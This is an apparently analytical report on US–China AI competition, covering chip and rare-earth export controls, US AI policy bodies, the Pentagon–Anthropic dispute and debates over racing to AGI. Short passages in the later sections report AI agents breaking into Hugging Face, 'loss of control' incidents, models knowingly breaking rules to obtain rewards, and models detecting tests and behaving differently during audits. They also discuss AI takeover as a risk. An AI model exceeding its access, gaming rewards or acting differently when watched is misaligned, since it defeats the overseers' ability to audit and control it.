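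Chinese officials have created demand for domestic chips by discouraging purchases from Nvidia. In August 2025 they urged companies to avoid the H20, which Washington had just allowed Nvidia to sell again, and in September the internet regulator told the largest companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new state-funded data centres had to use only Chinese chips. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, concedes that Chinese chips are less powerful than imported ones but says that their supply is guaranteed, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Washington's reversals over the H20 gave Chinese buyers reason to take that argument seriously.

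Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, which have plentiful power, were compensating by cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips. The subsidies help Huawei, but they also show how much worse off its customers would be without them.

Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" also encourages private companies to sell to the armed forces. Georgetown researchers examined nearly 2,900 AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024 and found that state-owned defence companies and institutes won the most, but that newer private companies and universities won a large share. This makes it harder for America to restrict only military users, because a Chinese company can use the same servers for consumers and the army.

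### How many chips, and how good

Huawei keeps its AI chip production secret, and outside estimates differ widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. The estimates differ partly because Huawei had obtained more than two million pieces of processor silicon from TSMC through intermediaries, and it is unclear how quickly it could turn them into finished chips. For 2026, Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C, then its best chip, according to Bloomberg.

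More recent figures come mainly from Huawei. *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (City News Service, 2026) reports that the company claims to have deployed over 1,000 "super-nodes", systems that link many 910C chips to work as one machine. A full system holds 384 chips, so 1,000 systems would contain up to 384,000. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei acknowledges it cannot meet demand. According to Inc. Russia, the company has raised the price of its newer 950DT chip by 60 per cent, citing a shortage of components.

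The main bottleneck is manufacturing. SMIC lacks ASML's best machines, so it must print the finest layers of a chip in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips. The December 2024 controls have also made high-speed memory scarce.

Huawei said in 2025 that its 950 series would perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, half as many as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would therefore have the raw processing power of about 80,000 H100s. Huawei expects each generation to be twice as fast as the last, so the 960DT should roughly match the H100. It is due in early 2027, three quarters earlier than Huawei first planned. By then Nvidia will have been selling Blackwell chips, which are more than twice as fast as the H100, for about two years.

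Huawei tries to make up the difference by linking more chips together, with plans for clusters of 100,000. This works best where electricity is cheap and the work can be split into parts that run independently. Software has improved too. Huawei's chip-design arm says Nvidia's programming tools matter less to leading laboratories than they did two years ago, and DeepSeek has released tools that make Huawei's chips easier to use. But according to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek and its competitors still train their models mostly on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones mainly to run them.

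Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast by analysts. Reaching that share would not necessarily mean success for Beijing, because Chinese companies' share can rise simply because Nvidia's sales in China have collapsed. The figure also leaves out chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected such rentals to supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 per cent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The institute made those forecasts before the November chip rule.

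Total processing power is a better measure. Chris McGuire, a supporter of the controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's output would be about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster. The estimate depends heavily on what SMIC can produce, but it would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for China to be close to the United States in making AI chips.

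### How rare-earth licences stopped factories

Rare earths are fairly common in the ground but difficult to separate, because they are so chemically alike that refiners must pass them through hundreds of stages of solvent extraction. China does 91 per cent of the world's rare-earth refining and 94 per cent of its magnet production, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). These figures match the International Energy Agency's for 2024. Small amounts of dysprosium or terbium keep magnets working at high temperatures in car motors, missiles and the precision stages of chipmaking machines.

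In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on almost every country, China's Commerce Ministry began requiring a licence to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Exporters had to explain who would use the goods and for what, and officials could take 45 working days to reply. Shipments almost stopped while companies waited, although Beijing had not banned exports. In May China exported about three-quarters fewer magnets than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week, Suzuki halted production of a small car in Japan, and several European parts makers shut down lines. Because the licence requirement covered exports to every country, it also hurt American allies that had no part in the dispute between Beijing and Washington.

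China and the United States agreed to a truce in Geneva in May and repaired it in London in June. In July the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that letting Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again was part of the deal over magnets. His statement is perhaps the clearest evidence that China's control over minerals has helped it get access to American chips.

On 29 September the United States extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by a listed one, potentially affecting tens of thousands of firms. Beijing called the move "extremely malicious" (Liu, 2025, *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move*). On 9 October it responded with controls on five more rare earths and on goods made in other countries with Chinese materials. For example, a German company would have needed Beijing's permission to sell a €1,000 magnet containing €1 worth of Chinese dysprosium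 to a customer in Texas, because the Chinese material made up 0.1 per cent of the magnet's value. Beijing also planned to review case by case any application involving advanced chips or AI research with possible military uses, and to refuse foreign military users.

China had copied the American foreign direct product rule and ownership test. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff, then met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Xi agreed to pause the October controls for a year, before China's rule on foreign-made goods took full effect. Trump lowered tariffs and suspended the American ownership rule.

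### What the truce covers

The truce suspends only some of China's export controls. Tin Tức's *Trung Quốc* (2026), a Vietnamese report based on China's state news agency, lists the suspended measures, which cover the five rare earths added in October 2025 and related equipment, along with some batteries, graphite and very hard industrial materials. The list does not include the seven rare earths controlled since April 2025, which still require licences. China has also suspended its December 2024 ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. The ban still applies to American military users, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

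| Chinese measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Controls on five more, and on foreign-made goods (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on these exports to American military users (December 2024) | In force |
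| Licences for certain legged robots (November 2026) | Start on 29 December 2026 |

The April licences remained in force after the truce, so Beijing can adjust shipments without announcing it. China exported a record 41,892 tonnes of magnets from January to August 2026, but only 9.6 per cent went to the United States, the lowest share in the series, according to the German investors' report *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026). Exports to the United States in August were 512 tonnes, 13 per cent less than a year earlier, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, attributes the pattern to Beijing's discretion and notes that China has also restricted sales to Japan since January. Some of the American decline may be due to buyers finding other suppliers, so the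 figures alone cannot prove that officials held shipments back.

Exports of rare-earth ores, metals and compounds, a category that excludes magnets, also suggest tighter supply. From January to October, their volume fell by 8.7 per cent and their value rose by 46.4 per cent, according to The Tribune's *China's rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc to USD 584.3 million* (2026). The average price per tonne therefore rose by about 60 per cent, though a shift towards more expensive elements may explain part of the increase.

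On 6 November the American negotiators told Vice Premier He Lifeng that Beijing must "immediately" meet its commitments on rare earths and farm purchases, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). Three days later China extended the suspension of its October controls, but only by two months. The US Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, and Washington is preparing replacements that would impose a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. The truce could therefore collapse over steel or cars, even if neither government takes new action on chips.

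### Beijing's reply to the November chip rule

The truce rested partly on an unwritten exchange, described by The Business Times, in which China kept exporting minerals while Washington held off on new technology controls. Beijing saw the November rule on rented chips as breaking that understanding. American officials could answer that the rule closed a loophole, and that the minerals had never flowed as promised.

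On 17 November the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reports that the Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction". China's own earlier rule for foreign-made magnets weakened that complaint. Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen two days later on friendly terms. Beijing could easily have retaliated by letting its suspension of the gallium ban lapse on 27 November, but it extended the suspension on 24 November.

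In Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said China was "having some patience" but still had many options. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China kept a "re-escalation switch" to use if Washington's next step on chips went further. The article also suggests that China is staying calm partly because Xi faces a Party congress next year in the middle of a purge. Trump's support for Huang, the best-known opponent of the controls, may also have reassured Beijing.

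On 30 November China announced that it would require licences to export certain legged robots, their joints and related software. The controls cover robots that meet several performance criteria, such as reaching 20 kilometres an hour and working in extreme heat or cold. According to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), the ministry said such robots can do military reconnaissance and bomb disposal. Officials did not connect the licences to the chip rule. A Reuters report in The Standard, *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology*, suggests that China may want to use another near-monopoly as leverage. Both explanations could be true, and the timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation.

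### Whether mutual dependence will last

In an April 2020 speech, Xi told officials to deter anyone from cutting off China's supplies by making foreign supply chains more dependent on China, and to build Chinese supply chains that nobody else could cut. American chip policy increasingly has the same aims. Each government wants to end its dependence on the other while keeping the other dependent on it, so they cannot both succeed.

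So far, the dependence has restrained both countries in the trade dispute. Washington backed down in 2025 when factories ran short of magnets, and Beijing did not use the gallium ban in response to the November rule. Trump also wanted farm sales, and Xi had domestic reasons to avoid a quarrel, so neither episode shows the effect of dependence alone. But it is hard to see why the United States would have softened its chip controls at all if it had not needed China's minerals.

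The same episodes led both sides to try to depend less on each other. From 1 January 2027 American defence contractors may not buy magnets mined, refined or made in China. Trump says the United States will have everything it needs in 10 months, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. That is not credible because the country is starting so far behind in refining, though several years might be enough. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong says China's priority is to end its dependence on the United States within two to three years. Investors seem to expect the November rule to help, since SMIC's shares rose by as much as 9 per cent the day after the announcement.

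Beijing is also trying to slow its customers' move to other suppliers. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports an American warning that new Chinese regulations could put companies at risk if they seek other suppliers or even check where their materials come from. China's Commerce Ministry says the regulations target no particular country and accuses Washington of double standards.

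China's leverage from rare earths will probably fade before American and allied leverage from chipmaking equipment. The United States and its allies know how to refine rare earths, and mainly need money, permits and customers willing to pay more than the Chinese price. China has to reproduce ASML's machines, which are among the most complicated anyone makes, and the network of suppliers behind them. If China's leverage is going to fade first, its leaders have a reason to use it while it still works. They seem much more likely to impose an embargo than to start a war, which would also cut China off from American and allied markets. But an embargo during a crisis over Taiwan could convince each side that the other was preparing to fight.

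Two-month extensions of the truce make this worse, because in Copeland's theory the risk of war depends on the trade that states expect, and no company can plan a refinery or a chip factory around a truce that ends in January. Both governments must plan for losing the supplies even if neither intends to cut them off.

Trade in minerals and magnets for weapons does even less to deter a war, because little of it remains for a war to interrupt. China already refuses to sell the banned minerals to American military users, and American law is about to exclude Chinese magnets from American weapons. The threat to civilian industry is a stronger deterrent, since car plants, hospitals and data centres on both sides would suffer within weeks. That deterrent would weaken if the two governments built up stocks or found other suppliers, as both are trying to do.

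## The American government's programme to stay ahead in AI

American officials want to speed up AI development at home and slow it down in China. Since 2024 two administrations have given private companies land, contracts, protection from foreign spies and, under Trump, lighter regulation. The companies still pay for most of the work and decide what to build, so the programme looks very little like the Manhattan Project, which its supporters often invoke.

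### From the 2024 memorandum to the AI Action Plan

President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024. He told the intelligence agencies to treat foreign operations against American AI companies as a top-priority threat and to share warnings with the companies. He also told the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, to try to test at least two frontier models for dangerous abilities before release. The tests were voluntary, and companies still decided whether to release a model afterwards.

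A month later, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like" AGI programme. The comparison was loose, because the government owned the plants that made the first atomic bombs, whereas the commission wanted Congress to fund long contracts with private AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before others. Congress did not create the programme.

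Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, published that July, contained more than 90 measures, many of them meant to remove rules that slow AI development. Under the plan, the Pentagon would negotiate priority access to commercial computing power for use in a national emergency. The Commerce Department would keep testing models for security risks with the companies' consent. Otherwise, the companies kept control of what they trained and when they released it.

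### Land, power and national laboratories

A large AI data centre can use as much electricity as a city, so developers need sites with a strong grid connection or room for a power plant. In his last week in office Biden ordered the Pentagon and the Energy Department to find federal land that companies could lease. Trump replaced that order in July 2025 with one that sped up permits for large data centres and dropped Biden's clean-energy conditions. The Energy Department chose four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. The companies must pay for the buildings and the power. In March 2026 several of the largest signed a White House pledge to pay for new electricity supply for their data centres.

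The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, is closer to a state programme. The Energy Department is linking the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories so that researchers can use AI in fields such as fusion and materials. In his order, Trump compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its goal is to speed up science, not to build AGI. The order itself provided no money. By the end of 2025, 24 organisations had agreed to take part, including Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The government depends on such companies for chips and the most capable models.

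### A tenth of Intel

In August 2025 the government became a large shareholder in Intel, the only American company trying to manufacture the most advanced chips. The Biden administration had awarded Intel grants for its factories. The Trump administration exchanged $8.9 billion of federal support, most of it grants not yet paid out, for about 10 per cent of the company.

The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, which left Intel's managers to choose its products and customers. It also got the right to buy another 5 per cent of the company at a fixed price if Intel gave up majority ownership of its factories. Officials evidently cared most about keeping those factories in American hands, in case chips from Taiwan stopped coming.

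### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon buys AI from the companies that the rest of the government is trying to help. In the summer of 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic did not allow the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control.

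Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that AI suppliers allow every lawful use of their models. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use Anthropic had ruled out, but objected to a supplier setting limits on military operations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with what AI surveillance could do.

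On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the defence supply chain, a label intended for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. Officials had earlier threatened to compel Anthropic's cooperation under the Defense Production Act of 1950. That threat was hard to reconcile with the label, because a government would hardly commandeer a product it considered a danger to its own forces. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work on the night of 27 February. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under another law.

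The American government lets AI companies decide how to train and test their models, but it will punish a company that tries to limit how the armed forces use them. The case is also a small example of how competition can weaken safeguards, since a company has less power to insist on a limit when a competitor is ready to sign. However, OpenAI said its own agreement kept similar limits, so the military's terms may have changed less than the dispute suggested.

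### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic returned to the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and to prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor would check those controls, and a committee of the company's board would receive the results.

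Under the accord, the government appoints no auditor and prescribes no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to write common standards themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to the accord's text, printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

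OpenAI has since given four outside organisations access to its unreleased models, source code and training data. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, one of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI linked the arrangement to the accord, but it had other reasons to act. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and California was suing the company over what the state called 80 incidents of "loss of control".

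On 3 December officials met the signatories and announced dates, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to hire an auditor and form an internal team by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The dates make it easier to embarrass a company that does nothing, but they don't define what an auditor should count as failure or give anyone the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model that fails.

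### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator with no background in technology (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task*, 2026). Other members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026), and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Trump's instruction was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" and to protect the interests of all Americans (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence*, 2026).

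Clayton said the Force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do about them, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The report is therefore due in about February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a charter that covers risks to banks, power, transport, farming and water supplies. The Force will also consider whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. At present, officials learn about many of these incidents only if a company chooses to report them.

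According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), the Force adopted the charter at its first meeting, in mid-October, and asked the president's science advisers to study three sets of risks: cyberattacks on infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and control of the models. The Justice Department set up its own task force under a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The task force will coordinate prosecutions, guard American AI against misuse by foreign states and criminals, and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

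None of these bodies can impose a safety rule on a laboratory. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force had no durable strategy backed by Congress. Democrats may soon have more power to act, since they won majorities in the November elections, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that they will investigate the technology companies.

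### The argument for primacy

Supporters of American primacy need to show only that racing to AGI is safer than coming second. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind this argument before arguing against it: AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends heavily on who gains that advantage, and some rival is already racing or likely to start. If all four are true, a country that holds back gives its rival the power to dominate it.

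To make the military case, Aschenbrenner pointed to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with far better technology defeated Iraq's large army in about 100 hours of ground fighting. He argued that if AI packs decades of research into a few years, a lead of a year or two could give one great power a similar advantage over another. A dictatorship that won could use AI to watch everyone and might never fall.

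He also thought a large lead would make AI safer. A laboratory two years ahead of its rival could spend six months repairing a model that deceives its users and still be in front, while one two months ahead could hardly stop to do so. With such a lead, the United States could also offer China a share of the benefits in return for not building superintelligence. This is the most attractive part of his argument, because the race would be a way to reach an agreement.

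Clayton made a simpler argument, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would make it easier to deal with threats from adversaries. That is surely true of some discoveries, since a defender who finds a flaw in the software that runs a power grid can repair it before an enemy finds it. But Clayton did not say what the United States must be first to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's race ends when one side gains a decisive advantage. A government that just wants to stay ahead never reaches a point where it can safely slow down, so it may never use its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped.

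### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that if the United States races China in AI, it could lose, trigger a war or lose control of the AI it builds.

At most one country can win the AI race, and it may not be the early leader. The technology behind a lead is also hard to keep secret. Miles Brundage, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, judged in 2025 that the leading companies were far from ready to stop a capable state from stealing their models. If he is right, American companies are paying for some of China's progress, and China is limited mainly by the computing power it has to run the models it steals. Aschenbrenner agreed that security was poor but concluded that laboratories should protect their secrets better, not slow their research. The American government shares intelligence with the companies but has left most of the security work to them.

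The main risk of war is that a rival would attack preventively. American officials raise this risk when they promise dominance, whether or not AGI could make it possible.

Loss of control has no close precedent in earlier arms races. Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour that looks right, but many goals could produce the same behaviour, and the model might act on the wrong one after deployment. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get rewards. They add that frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them. This is a serious weakness in the White House accord, because an auditor may approve a model that behaves well only during the audit.

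Experts disagree about how likely a disaster is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 per cent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The question covered systems well short of superintelligence, so the answers are weak evidence about human extinction, though better evidence that the problem is not a fringe concern.

Competition seems to make careful development harder. Brundage reported that companies had once held finished models back for many months, but by 2025 often gave outside testers only days or weeks. He conceded that better procedures explained some of this change. He also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reserved the right to relax their safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs. Each policy is understandable for a company that fears being left behind, but together they allow the least careful company to lower the standard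 for everyone.

### When racing pays

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as developing AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. A racing government avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rival's. The chip controls and Trump's resistance to regulation fit this description fairly well. But Genesis and the federal sites also serve ordinary economic aims, and officials talk about leading in AI more often than about reaching AGI.

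The paper represents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. The payoffs are as follows, with the American payoff first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China in reverse. Both end up with 2, when they could have had 3 if both had held back. Only the order of the numbers matters. RAND has also published a game-theory study that treats the AGI race as a possible prisoner's dilemma.

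Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the payoffs are wrong because a race endangers its winner too. The catastrophes they discuss include a takeover by AI that does not share human goals, misuse by whoever controls the AI, and a preventive war. Rapid change could also bring down one social system after another, or competitors could gradually hand over power to AI because each felt it had to. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so doubting that AI will take over is not a reason to dismiss the others.

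Suppose these risks halve both payoffs from racing, from 4 to 2 for racing alone and from 2 to 1 for racing against a rival. The United States then does best by matching China's choice, holding back if China holds back (3 against 2) and racing if China races (1 against 0). Taken literally, these numbers make racing worthwhile only if the chance that China races is above one half.

With these payoffs, each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. China's current policies support their view, because they favour spreading AI through the economy. They also argue that each country can influence what the other does, so American racing could prompt the Chinese racing that is supposed to justify it.

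They also question how much the winner would gain, since reaching AGI first might not bring complete domination. If the winner's advantage is smaller or slower to arrive, coming second is less terrible and holding back is less risky.

Supporters of racing reasonably reply that some of the catastrophes, such as a gradual transfer of power to AI, could occur without a race between countries, because companies would still compete. The important question is how much racing adds to each danger, and nobody has measured that. Supporters also argue that slower development would slow safety research, because researchers need powerful models to study and may need AI to help them. This argument supports building better models, but it hardly justifies leaving less time between building a model and releasing it.

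Neither side can easily answer the problem of detection. If China could race in secret, an American government that held back might find out too late and end up with the worst outcome in the table. The critics' alternative therefore needs a way for each country to see roughly what the other is doing.

### Kreps's argument for moving faster

Sarah Kreps thinks that faster AI development could help countries see what their rivals are doing. She builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that states assume the worst when they cannot tell a rival's defensive measures from its offensive ones. Her example is the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The years before AGI could be similarly dangerous, so she would prefer them to be short.

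She does not defend racing in secret, because governments would need to see enough of each other's progress to update their expectations. They could do so through published tests, estimates of computing power and energy use, and disclosures about new models. She notes that the AI Action Plan's support for open models, which anyone can download and examine, would help. Once AGI arrived, leaders could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate. Rival governments could agree on common assumptions and formats for these simulations, so that a manoeuvre meant as a warning would be less likely to look like an attack.

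Kreps admits that openness creates its own prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may lose out if its rival does not. She proposes small steps that each side can verify. This is sensible, but the benefit then comes from openness, which governments could also practise while developing AI more slowly.

Her case for speed also depends on her timetable. She assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would leave nuclear powers uncertain for a long time. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable task that people now do on them. If he is even roughly right, the period of uncertainty will be short anyway, and moving faster would mostly reduce the time available for testing.

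Clearer information would not remove every cause of war, because in Fearon's terms it helps with private information but does little to solve a commitment problem. A Chinese government that knew the United States would soon have a decisive advantage might be more tempted to attack than one that was unsure.

### Preparing for AGI without trying to win

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prepare to survive the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it first. They reject the assumption that the country must choose between racing and slowing down. The government would make data centres and the rest of the AI industry harder to disrupt, and would develop defences against the new weapons and tactics that AI might give an enemy. American companies could continue developing AI at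 whatever pace they chose.

Frelinger and Mueller draw on what steadied the Cold War's nuclear rivalry. Submarines and hardened missile silos meant that neither superpower could expect to disarm the other by surprise, so each had less reason to strike early or to fear that the other would. Similarly, a country that could withstand its rival's first AGI would have less reason to start a war to stop its rival from building one. If the country's data centres could survive an attack, its rival would gain less by attacking them.

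Resilience could also benefit a country in peacetime. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that accidents and misuse will reduce a country's gains from AI, and that the first country to reach AGI may not have the largest net benefit over time. Suppose one country reaches AGI two years before another and gains $100 billion a year from it, but loses $40 billion of that to failures and attacks. The second country gains the same amount but loses only $15 billion. Its net gain is $85 billion a year, compared with $60 billion for the first country, so its total gain overtakes the first country's just under seven years after the first country reaches AGI.

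Jackson's argument assumes that the winner cannot use its head start to stop the loser from catching up. If AGI brought a decisive strategic advantage within months, the loser might never benefit from its lower losses. Defences can also alarm a rival. Chinese planners might see an American shield against AI-enabled weapons as preparation for an attack, much as Soviet planners feared that missile defences would let the United States strike first and survive the retaliation. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, which might reduce that fear if China believed the assurances.

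Even so, a government that does not know how quickly AI will develop has good reason to start with measures that help in most cases. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) similarly argue for planning now for crises that may come within a few years, whether one is optimistic or sceptical about the technology. Stronger water systems and power grids, for example, would help against ordinary hackers even if AGI never arrived. The Super Intelligence Force is already looking at such risks, so its report could recommend much of what Frelinger and Mueller propose, although Trump created the Force to keep America first.

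## The Gulf states' bargain for American chips

American companies want to build some of their largest data centres in the Persian Gulf because the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia can supply money and electricity faster than most places in the United States. Since May 2025, Washington has agreed to let both countries have advanced chips in return. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran damaged three commercial data centres in the region. The merits of the bargain now depend partly on whether the data centres can be defended.

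### What the two sides trade

A new AI campus in the United States can wait years for a grid connection. In the UAE, state-backed companies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (The National, 2026) describes this coordination as a bigger advantage than the energy itself. The National is an Abu Dhabi newspaper and may be partial, but it cites specific projects. One, due in 2027, combines 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to supply one gigawatt day and night. State utilities are also building a one-gigawatt gas plant specifically for data centres.

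The UAE also offers capital and a break with Chinese suppliers. AP linked the country's access to chips to its pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centres in the United States for Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The break had begun by 2024. G42, the Abu Dhabi company at the centre of the deals, was already removing Huawei equipment when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it that year.

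In exchange, both governments want chips and access to the best models, so that they can earn income from something other than oil. They also want American protection. Hosting OpenAI and Oracle gives two influential American companies a stake in the host country's security, although it can also attract attacks.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

On 15 May 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a 26-square-kilometre campus near Abu Dhabi. It would have five gigawatts of capacity and run on nuclear, solar and gas power. G42 would build it and American companies would help operate it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such site outside the United States, within 3,200 kilometres of nearly half the world's population.

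At full load, the five-gigawatt campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, about a quarter of the roughly 173 terawatt-hours the UAE used in 2025. A single gigawatt of that capacity would use 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, almost three times the roughly 3 terawatt-hours that all the country's existing data centres used in 2025.

So far the companies are building only the first gigawatt, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE. G42's partners in it are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The first 200 megawatts were due to start running by the end of 2026. El Colombiano's *Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* quoted an executive at a state-owned AI company, who said in October that work had "never stopped" during the war and that the first 200 megawatts were almost finished. The National was less sure about progress and said that everything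 beyond the first gigawatt was still only planned.

### Humain and Saudi Arabia's targets

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns most of the country's AI effort through Humain, a company launched in May 2025. Humain first ordered 18,000 Nvidia chips and now aims for three gigawatts of data centres by 2030 and more than six by 2034, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

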